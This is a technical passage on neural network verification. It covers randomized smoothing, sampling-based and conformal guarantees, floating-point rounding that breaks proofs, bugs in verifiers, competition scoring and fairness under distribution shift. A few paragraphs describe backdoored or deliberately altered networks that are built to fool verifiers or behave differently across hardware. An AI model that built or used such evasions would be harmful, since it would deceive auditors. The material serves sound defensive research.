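Nobody can define the set of all photographs of a stop sign by giving a range for each pixel, so some researchers put a second network, which generates images, in front of the one they want to verify. In one benchmark, the generator produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four values that control the surroundings. The verifier checks that the other network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true distance for every combination of these inputs within a small range. Three tools solved all 21 instances in 2025. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce within that range, but these may not include real photographs.

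## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Verifiers often run out of time on large networks. Sampling is cheaper, but a conclusion drawn from a sample always involves a probability, and it matters what that probability refers to. Compare two claims about a classifier of road signs:

- Worst case: with 99.9% confidence, every image within the radius gets the label "stop sign".
- Average case: at least 99.9% of the images within the radius get the label "stop sign".

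Researchers use "probabilistic robustness" for both the worst-case claim and the average-case claim. The worst-case claim is about ordinary local robustness, and the 99.9% describes how far we can trust the certificate. The average-case claim allows exceptions, and "99.9% of the images" has no meaning until we specify a distribution over them.

A property can hold with high probability without holding for every input. The two-unit network from the previous section fails local robustness at a radius of 0.8 around (1, 0), but its output stays positive for 98.9% of inputs drawn uniformly from that region.

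### Randomized smoothing

The best-known method for worst-case claims comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). At the time, it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 categories. Earlier papers had proposed randomized smoothing with smaller guaranteed radii.

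The method replaces the network M with a new classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that M gives most often to copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. To certify g at x, the tester takes four steps:

1. Run M on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run M on n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many get that label.
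3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p for the true share of noisy copies that get the label.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify that g gives this label to every image within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) ≈ 1.96. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Step 2 needs fresh copies for the same reason a lender needs fresh applicants after choosing a model.

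To see where the radius comes from, suppose that M gives the label "stop sign" to 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph, with σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The share labeled "stop sign" falls fastest if M's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. The noise along any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, which puts this boundary 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 1.16 from the photograph. The share after the move is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − r/σ). This bound is 91% for r = 0.5 and reaches 50% at r = 1.16, so "stop sign" remains the majority label for any smaller r.

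This argument depends only on M's 99% share, so it works for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from that share alone.

### How large the radius can be

The Wald interval would be useless in step 3, because it has zero width when all the copies agree. Testers use the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson instead. It is the value of p at which a count as high as the observed one would have probability α, the error level. If all n copies agree, then pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001:

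| Noisy copies | Copies that agree | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 1.98σ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29σ |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Even a network that gives every image the same label can be certified only to a radius of 3.81σ with 100,000 noisy copies. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million. The tester could raise σ instead, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the best classifier used σ = 1, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

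Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each, out of 255. The robustness benchmarks in the verification competition mostly limit the change to each value separately instead. To cover every change of up to 2 levels per value, smoothing would need a radius of about 3.0 on ImageNet, but only 0.43 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

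### What the error level permits

At α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Someone who certifies 10,000 images can therefore expect up to ten wrong certificates, without knowing which they are. The actual number is probably smaller, because a certificate is wrong only if both the bound on p is too high and the network comes close to the flat-boundary worst case.

A tester who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are right can divide α by 10,000, which lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Certifying the same image 20 times and keeping the largest radius raises the permitted chance of error to about 2%.

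These probabilities are more trustworthy than the ones in a fairness audit. A lender can only hope that its test applicants resemble the people who will apply next year, but a smoothing tester generates the noise and so knows its distribution. (Computers do only approximate Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic.)

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network M. Suppose M contains a backdoor that reverses its decision whenever the last digits of the pixel values form a secret code. Noise scrambles those digits, so the backdoor hardly ever affects the noisy copies. The certificate for g is therefore correct, but M still has a counterexample next to every image. If a company certifies g and then installs M because one run takes less compute than hundreds, the certificate does not apply to the product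 it sells.

M also has to recognise noisy images, or g will be useless. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images for this reason, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the need for this training among the method's main limitations.

Predicting with g also requires sampling. With 100 noisy copies per image, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's label, but may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure abstains, in which case a car could get no answer for a stop sign that has a valid certificate.

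### Estimating the share of violations

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argued for average-case claims and proposed measuring the probability of a violation under a chosen distribution of inputs. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly make some mistakes, and a manufacturer who learns only that the property is violated can't tell whether those mistakes affect one input in a hundred or one in a trillion.

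Plain sampling works if violations are common, but needs about 10¹⁴ draws to find a hundred cases of a one-in-a-trillion event. Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting, which physicists developed around 1950 to study particles passing through shields. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to a violation and reaches zero when the violation occurs. For a classifier, this can be the best wrong label's score minus the right label's. The procedure is:

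1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher and higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares.

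Twelve rounds with a share of 0.1 each give an estimate of 10⁻¹². They take about 120 million runs of the network, roughly a millionth of what plain sampling would need.

Webb and colleagues tried splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties were false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations, even with ten billion draws.

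Any counterexample that splitting finds is real, but its estimates come without a guarantee. Because the procedure discards inputs with low scores, its random steps may never reach a violating region surrounded by them. Cohen and colleagues decided against splitting because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to supply such guarantees, with bounds that stay valid across all the levels. It also learns the measure of closeness from data, which helps when no natural score exists.

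### Proving a bound on the share

A verifier can bound the violation probability without sampling, by proving that the property holds in some parts of the region and fails in others. In the two-unit network at radius 0.8, x₁ ranges from 0.2 to 1.8. The output is positive wherever x₁ is above 0.25, which covers 96.9% of the region. The output is zero or negative wherever x₁ is at most 0.25 and x₂ is between −0.25 and 0.25, which covers another 1.0%. Under a uniform distribution, the probability of a positive output is therefore between 96.9% and 99.0%. Splitting the remaining 2.1% would narrow the range.

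*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed ranges of this kind. It uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which helps it choose useful parts of the input space to verify. *BaB-prob* (2025) applies branch and bound to claims such as "the label survives Gaussian noise with probability at least 0.95". When inputs have many dimensions, however, computing the exact probability of even one part can be slow, and if it is estimated from samples instead, the result again holds only at some confidence level.

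### Conformal methods

Some verifiers now use conformal inference, which needs only the ability to run the network on samples. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply it to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. In outline:

1. Draw inputs from a chosen distribution over the region, and build a rough set around the network's outputs.
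2. Draw m more inputs from the same distribution, and measure how far each output lies from the rough set.
3. Sort these distances, and enlarge the set by one of the largest.
4. Check whether the enlarged set contains a violation.

Hashemi and colleagues usually took m = 8,000 and the second-largest distance. The enlarged set then contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs (the coverage), with 99.7% confidence. The coverage falls below 99.9% only if at most one of the 8,000 inputs came from the 0.1% with the largest distances, which has a probability of 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.003.

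The set covers all pixels at once, which matters for large images. One of the networks, with 12.5 million parameters, labels street scenes of 720 by 960 pixels. If each pixel had a separate certificate with an error level of 0.1%, up to 691 certificates could be wrong on average. The conformal method took about 18 minutes per image on this network. Hashemi and colleagues define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same under every allowed change to the image. Their certificate covers only 99.9% of the changes, weighted by the sampling distribution, so it does not establish robustness by their definition.

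Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (*NNV3*, 2026) added the method to the verifier NNV. With 9,230 samples, both coverage and confidence reach 99.9%. They tested three properties of an object detector from the verification competition, and NNV returned "holds" for each within about two minutes. They state that the set may omit the outputs of some inputs. Ladner and colleagues list a second competition tool, n2v, that also offers conformal verification.

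*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampled bounds within linear bound propagation. Its results hold for at least a chosen fraction of the input region, with a stated confidence.

Sampling-based answers vary in quality. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 answers in the regular track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and 55 of these came from SobolBox, which offers no conformal guarantee.

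Conformal calibration can also reduce the computation that smoothing needs. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Its method trains another network to predict the shares of noisy copies, and calibrates the predicted radii once. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation, with guarantees that are marginal, meaning they hold on average over cases. The error level in ordinary smoothing applies to each image separately, even if an attacker chose it. With a marginal guarantee, an attacker who can choose the image may pick one for which the calibrated radius is too large.

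### A region too small to sample

The score described earlier adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of +1 or −1, and the label flips if the score rises by 5,000ε. An attacker can flip it by moving every value by ε/2, half the permitted change, but random changes almost never do.

Every average-case method would pass this model. A conformal test with 9,230 samples would find no violation. Multilevel splitting would move towards the violating region but stop before reaching it, because it must treat probabilities below some floor as zero (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment by Webb and colleagues). These results would be correct, because the share of violations is negligible, but they would not show whether an attacker could find a violation.

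Smoothing also relies on random samples, but it detects the problem. With σ = 25ε, the noise typically moves the score by 2,500ε, so it flips the label for about 2.3% of noisy copies, which is easy to measure. The certified radius is then just under 25ε × 2 = 50ε, the Euclidean length of the attack. The allowed changes extend to a distance of 100ε, so the certificate correctly does not cover all of them. Smoothing works here because its noise is far larger than the changes it has to rule out, whereas average-case methods sample only from the allowed changes.

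Training results also show that average-case robustness is a poor substitute for worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models from 13 training methods. Training on the output of attacks usually improved both kinds of robustness but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Methods designed for average-case robustness kept accuracy higher but left models less robust to attacks.

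### When to tolerate a violation rate

A tolerated violation rate is the right specification when the inputs are random, someone can justify their assumed distribution, and the application can withstand the resulting number of failures. Sensor noise in a camera may meet these conditions. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be inappropriate against an effective adversary, because the counterexamples may lie in a region of probability zero.

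Separate evidence is needed that the sampling distribution resembles the conditions the model will face. Uniform changes to each pixel are easy to sample but look nothing like rain or glare, so a failure rate of one in a million under uniform noise doesn't imply a similar rate on a wet road.

The acceptable violation rate should also depend on how often the system runs. For a camera that processes 30 frames per second, a rate of one in a million means about one violation in every nine hours of driving. If violations come in runs because successive frames are similar, the average is the same but the car may miss a sign completely. A manufacturer would do better to set the tolerance per sign or per journey.

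Tolerating violations is harder to justify for fairness than for robustness. Random sensor noise exposes every driver to a similar small risk, but a lender's deterministic model treats the same application the same way every time. If changing an applicant's group would reverse the decision for 0.1% of applicants, the violation is certain for those people and affects only them.

Tumlin and colleagues report a related figure, the share of people for whom NNV can certify fairness. For two small networks trained on the Adult census data, NNV certified fairness for 89% and 87% of people when only the protected attribute could change, and for 22% and 27% when the other features could also move by up to 0.10. The rest may include undecided cases as well as genuine violations. A lender that cares only about changes to the protected attribute can check each applicant instead of relying on a rate,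 by running the model once for each group and sending any disagreement to a loan officer.

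## Why a proved property can fail in the running program

The proof that the two-unit network keeps its label at a radius of 0.5 treats f as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. The running program therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof, and a property can hold for one and fail for the other.

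### The order of addition

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which consist of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 64-bit version, called double precision, has 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion), but just above that only the even ones. If a program adds 1 to 2⁵³, the computer rounds the result back down to 2⁵³. Adding from left to right therefore gives

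2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

but swapping the last two terms gives

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, the answer is 1 either way. Neural networks mostly run in a 32-bit format, where the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A network layer can add up thousands of products, and the network's definition doesn't fix the order. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and work on them in parallel, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations that someone else has run, lists the scheduling of this parallel work as one reason results vary.

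Rounding usually changes a result only slightly, but some properties depend on exact equality. Suppose a lender's score is the sum of three terms, and changing an applicant's group swaps the first and the third. For one applicant, the terms are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in group A, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in group B. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove that the group never affects the score. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001 in A and 0.6 in B, so if the lender approves scores above 0.6, the applicant gets the loan only in group A. Few applicants will be this close to the threshold, and the lender can catch them by running the real program once for each group, which includes its rounding in the check.

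Rounding can even break a property of a single short formula. The function x/(|x| + 1), called SoftSign, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the program returns 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it returns 0.93749994. The second denominator lies halfway between two numbers that the computer can represent, and the computer rounds it up. If x were an applicant's income, the program would sometimes give a higher income a lower score, even though the formula provably never does.

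A proved property can fail because of rounding in the running model or an error in the verifier. The verifier is also a program, so it may round its own bounds in the wrong direction or contain an ordinary bug.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. Let f be the mathematical function, arranged so that f(x) ≥ 0 means that x gets the right label. A theoretically sound verifier answers "holds" only if

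f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

A practically sound verifier answers "holds" only if

z ≥ 0 for every representable x in the region and every z in r(x, E)

E is the environment in which the program runs, including the number format, the hardware and the possible orders of addition. r(x, E) is the set of all outputs the program could return for x in that environment. It is a set because the order of addition can change between runs, which can change the output.

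A verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up is theoretically sound. If it computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, it gets a range from 0 to 2, which contains both results that a program might return. If it cancels the two large terms first, nothing needs rounding, and the range contains only the exact answer, 1, but a program that adds from left to right returns 0. To be practically sound, the verifier has to allow for every order that the program might use. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers in decreasing order doesn't always produce the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the lowest result is NP-hard, in which case no efficient method is likely to exist.

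They also altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. One altered network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another's accuracy depended on the batch size. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, it was 0.11% when the program took one image at a time and 98.11% when it took ten.

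Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, and none was practically sound. All ten detected the network sensitive to batch size, but they failed on a network whose behaviour changed with the number format and on the hardest of three networks whose behaviour changed with the order of addition. That last network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, but a sound verifier should still have ruled out the possibility that it would fail.

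### Ordinary models and altered ones

These networks were designed to fail, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked for failures in ordinary networks. The experiments used a certifier by Tobler and others that applies the Lipschitz check, which requires the margin m to exceed K × ε. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the running network. The Lipschitz check usually underestimates how robust a network is, and the underestimate might have been large enough to keep the certificates true despite the rounding.

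Murray found false certificates for all three of the naturally trained image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard radii for these models are between 0.14 and 0.3. Murray also searched at the standard radii, using test images and altered images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and found no false certificates. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are very small, and most test images pass the check by a wide margin.

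A robustness proof is more likely to fail in the running program when the image only just passes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed test images until an exact solver could barely prove that the network was robust around them. They ran each of 64 images through five implementations of the network's convolution layers and found a real counterexample to the solver's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. The networks had ordinary weights, and the perturbation radii were normal. An incomplete verifier certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so it made no false claims about the dimmed images. An exact solver lacks the margin for numerical error that the incomplete verifier's looser bounds provide, and someone who can choose the input can choose one near the limit.

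Someone who can choose the weights can make more certificates fail. Murray altered the three classifiers so that their rounding errors grew greatly but the certifier's results hardly changed. Each classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. At the standard radii, the search then found counterexamples to 24 certificates for the digit classifier (0.25% of those issued), 204 for a classifier of clothing photographs (2.5%) and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier (7.9%). These are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples.

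Defenders of ordinary verification can reasonably reply that natural models are rarely affected. A company that trained its own model and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic probably has more serious gaps. The reply is weaker for the shorter number formats that some hardware uses to save time and memory. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for natural models at radii of up to 0.009, much closer to the radii people care about.

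Jia and Rinard describe a user who runs a verifier to decide whether to accept somebody else's network. If the user has reason to distrust the supplier, a good result from a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic isn't reassuring, because such a verifier gives nearly the same results for Murray's natural and altered networks. Accuracy doesn't help either, because it is also nearly the same for both. A supplier might also swap the model after the audit, which no analysis of the original can prevent. The user needs a limit on the rounding errors of the particular network that arrived.

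### An allowance for rounding

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, e.g. 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because an attacker can build a network with rounding errors larger than any margin chosen in advance. Raising the Lipschitz constant doesn't work either. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running program has no useful Lipschitz constant.

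Murray instead keeps the constant K for the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding:

m > K × ε + E₁ + E₂

Here m is the margin that the program computes at the certified input. E₁ and E₂ are upper limits on the rounding error in the computed margin, E₁ at the certified input and E₂ at any other input within ε. The exact margin at the certified input is at least m − E₁. Moving to another input within ε lowers the exact margin by at most K × ε, and rounding there lowers the computed margin by at most E₂. If the inequality holds, the computed margin at the other input is still positive, so the label stays the same.

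For the two-unit network at (1, 0), the margin m is 1.5 and K is 2, so a radius of 0.7 uses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 of the margin and leaves 0.1 for rounding errors. That is more than enough for a natural network in 32-bit arithmetic, but an altered network with rounding errors of 0.2 would fail the check.

The limits have to cover the worst case, so the new check certifies fewer inputs. Running the model in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring its actual errors recovers some of the loss. For four of the six models that Murray tested, these shares of the test inputs received a certificate:

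| Model | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing photographs | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the task. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and the largest CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times the certified radius. This ratio is 35 for a handwriting classifier with the same architecture, which lost only 1.2 percentage points. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it issued no certificates for the altered networks at the standard radii. It takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop.

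In 16-bit arithmetic, the certification method certified nothing for any model. When a program adds n terms, the worst-case error is roughly n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, n × u is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻²⁴, and 1.5 in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻¹¹. The 16-bit bound therefore allows an error larger than all the terms put together. Real errors are usually far smaller because many of them cancel, but a proof must also cover the cases where they don't.

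An older verifier, ERAN, also accounts for rounding in the running network, but its 32-bit analysis verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the five image models in Murray's comparison. Szász and colleagues also made verification methods, including those in ERAN, give wrong results by running a network in a different number format from the one the verifier had used. Murray's guarantee assumes standard rounding rules. Some software breaks these rules by replacing extremely small numbers with zero, but Murray extends the theory to cover that case. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but not the Python program that applies it.

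### Rounding in the verifier and in the noise

Suppose a verifier is checking that a network's output is always positive. If the exact lower bound on the output is −10⁻⁹ but rounding inside the verifier turns it into +10⁻⁹, the verifier will wrongly report that it has proved the property. According to Murray, many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

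Verifiers can avoid this by rounding every bound outwards, as PyRAT does, or by calculating with exact fractions, which can be very slow. The one-off calculation of the layer constants for the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours with fractions. Murray reduced this to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic, tracking the rounding error and proving that the result is never too low.

The same problem can affect a certified radius. Murray cites Jin and others, who showed that rounding in a certifier's own calculation can make the radius too large, and found adversarial examples inside the radius it reported.

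Randomized smoothing is better protected against rounding inside the network, because its guarantee applies to any function M, including one computed with rounding errors. But the guarantee also assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian and is added to the image exactly, whereas a computer draws the noise from a finite list of values and rounds each sum. The last digits of a noisy pixel can then retain traces of the original pixel that exact noise would have hidden. A network that reacted to these digits could treat the noisy copies of two nearby images very differently, and the vote could change by more than the formula allows. An ordinary network is unlikely to react to them, so here too the main concern is that a supplier might have designed the network to do so.

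### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are difficult to test on hard problems because nobody knows the right answers. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or the counterexample may be hard to find. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers by training 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks, including AutoAttack, failed to find. This left 206 regions for which "holds" is certainly the wrong answer.

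The benchmark exposed errors in three established tools. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace blocks of neighbouring values with their averages. When splitting problems by unit, both tools reported proofs for all ten regions that contained hidden counterexamples. The error came from a library they share, which treated the blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of the third tool, Marabou, reported false proofs for three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with an external solver, but they have not found the exact cause.

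The pooling bug also shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence. Two tools from different universities gave the same wrong answers because they used the same code. On most of the 26 networks, however, no tool reported a false proof. The networks are also small and artificial, so although the benchmark can expose bugs, we can't use it to estimate how often verifiers are wrong about networks in use.

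### Disputed answers in the competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP, who have had to decide what counts as a wrong answer, found in 2025 that some counterexamples produced different outputs when replayed on other hardware. An input that broke the property on the machine where it was found might satisfy it on the machine used to check it.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the 2025 results twice. The first time, they accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when they replayed it. The second time, they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The number of incorrect answers or missing counterexamples in the regular track rose from the 62 mentioned earlier to 495:

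| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The looser rule produced more errors because it accepted more counterexamples, and each newly accepted counterexample made every "holds" answer to the same problem wrong. The looser rule also reversed the order of NNV and another tool in the final ranking. Most of the change came from SobolBox, which doesn't produce proofs, but all the other tools in the table also lost answers that had counted as correct.

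Under the compromise that Ladner and colleagues adopted for 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, but its output may miss the required value by up to 10⁻⁴. A tool still gets its points for such a near miss, but the organisers don't use it to penalise tools that answered "holds". They replay every counterexample with one fixed version of the software to make scoring reproducible. They acknowledge that this reference program also rounds, so in borderline cases its results can't establish what is true of the exact network or of other implementations.

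In the 2026 regular track, the count of incorrect results or missing counterexamples was 955 for a new tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A late bug that corrupted Agate's counterexample files explains part of its total. These counts combine false proofs with badly recorded counterexamples, so they don't measure how often a tool wrongly reported "holds".

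### Verifying the software itself

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. Software verifiers analyse programs, usually in C, and can follow the rounding rules for each operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 examples with known answers. The examples ranged from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the examples and an incorrect one for 3%. For the rest, they ran out of time or memory, or could not handle the code.

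CBMC gave the most correct answers (371) but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The tools' average success rate was highest on single layers, at 42%. It was below 10% for every category of whole networks, and zero for networks that model the motion of physical systems.

Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the examples but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. For now, software verification is realistic for small components, such as an activation function in a controller, but not for most of the networks that specialised verifiers can handle.

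The translation into C also gave a small indication of how often rounding changes an answer for networks nobody has tampered with. Manino and colleagues replayed the counterexamples for 208 properties that competition tools had already refuted, this time on the C versions of the networks. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples still worked.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and fixed environments

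Another option is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as a possible route to practical soundness. Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a small unit, as when a bank counts in cents. Adding them involves no rounding, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. With 64-bit whole numbers, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1 in any order. Multiplication may still need rounding, but the error has a known limit, which a verifier can include in its bounds.

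Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed units, so that the program can round away any error and match the verifier's calculation exactly. In the extreme case, every weight and intermediate value is +1 or −1, and verification can be both sound and complete. But developers have to design the network around this restriction, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

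Developers who want to keep floating-point numbers can instead hold the computing environment constant. Bound propagation is practically sound if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules as the program. *TAO* points out that making results reproducible slows the software and takes more engineering work. The proof also stops applying if someone moves the model to a different processor or changes the batch size in a way that alters the order of addition.

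### Proofs that another program can check

Proofs that a separate program can check, such as the Farkas certificates described earlier, guard against rounding errors and bugs in the verifier. For example, a checker with the correct definition of average pooling should have rejected the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The checker can also be small enough for people to inspect. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that each method of producing proofs works only with a particular verifier, so it can't test most others.

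A machine-checked proof covers only the arithmetic it describes. The certifier that Murray tested had a machine-checked proof that it was correct, and it made no rounding errors itself, yet networks it had certified violated the certified properties when they ran. To cover the running program, a proof has to describe the program's number format, its rounding, and every order of addition it might use.

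## Whether the property lasts after the test

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of urban applicants and 40% of rural ones in both group A and group B. At first, half of the applicants in each group are urban, so both groups have an approval rate of 60% and statistical parity holds. The lender then opens rural branches, and the urban share of group B's applicants falls to one quarter. Group B's approval rate drops to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, which leaves a gap of 10 percentage points although the model has not changed.

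The gap here is always 0.4 times the difference between the groups' urban shares, so it could reach 0.40 if one group were entirely urban and the other entirely rural.

### Which properties depend on the population

Proofs of local robustness or causal fairness don't depend on a population, so they stay true whoever uses the model. They can still become less useful when the population changes. For example, if a car starts driving at night, a verifier may be able to certify fewer of its camera images.

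Parity gaps, accuracy and violation rates are averages over a population, so a change in the population can alter them. Equalised odds is less exposed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied what happens when the share of people who would repay changes within each group, but good payers have the same features as before and so do defaulters. True positive rates concern only good payers, and false positive rates only defaulters. Both therefore stay the same, and equalised odds survives. The approval rate mixes the two:

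approval rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Here π is the share of the group that would repay, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Say a recession hits only group B:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (π) | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 56% | 44% |
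| Approved applicants who repay | 86% | 86% | 73% |

Equalised odds still holds, but a parity gap of 0.12 has appeared. Predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in each group, has failed too. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a better-than-chance classifier can satisfy exact parity before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups' repayment rates have one particular ratio. When the groups have the same error rates, as here, both rates must rise or fall by the same amount.

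The lender can also solve the formula for π to estimate it from B's approval rate, without waiting to see who repays. If that rate falls to 0.44, π is (0.44 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40. Asiaee and Aryan use estimates of this kind to choose new approval thresholds that restore parity.

This calculation fails if the features of good payers change, as happened with the rural branches. Suppose 60% of applicants in both areas would repay, and the model approves 90% of urban good payers but only 60% of rural ones. The true positive rate is then 75% in A and 67.5% in B, so equalised odds fails along with parity.

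### Kinds of distribution shift

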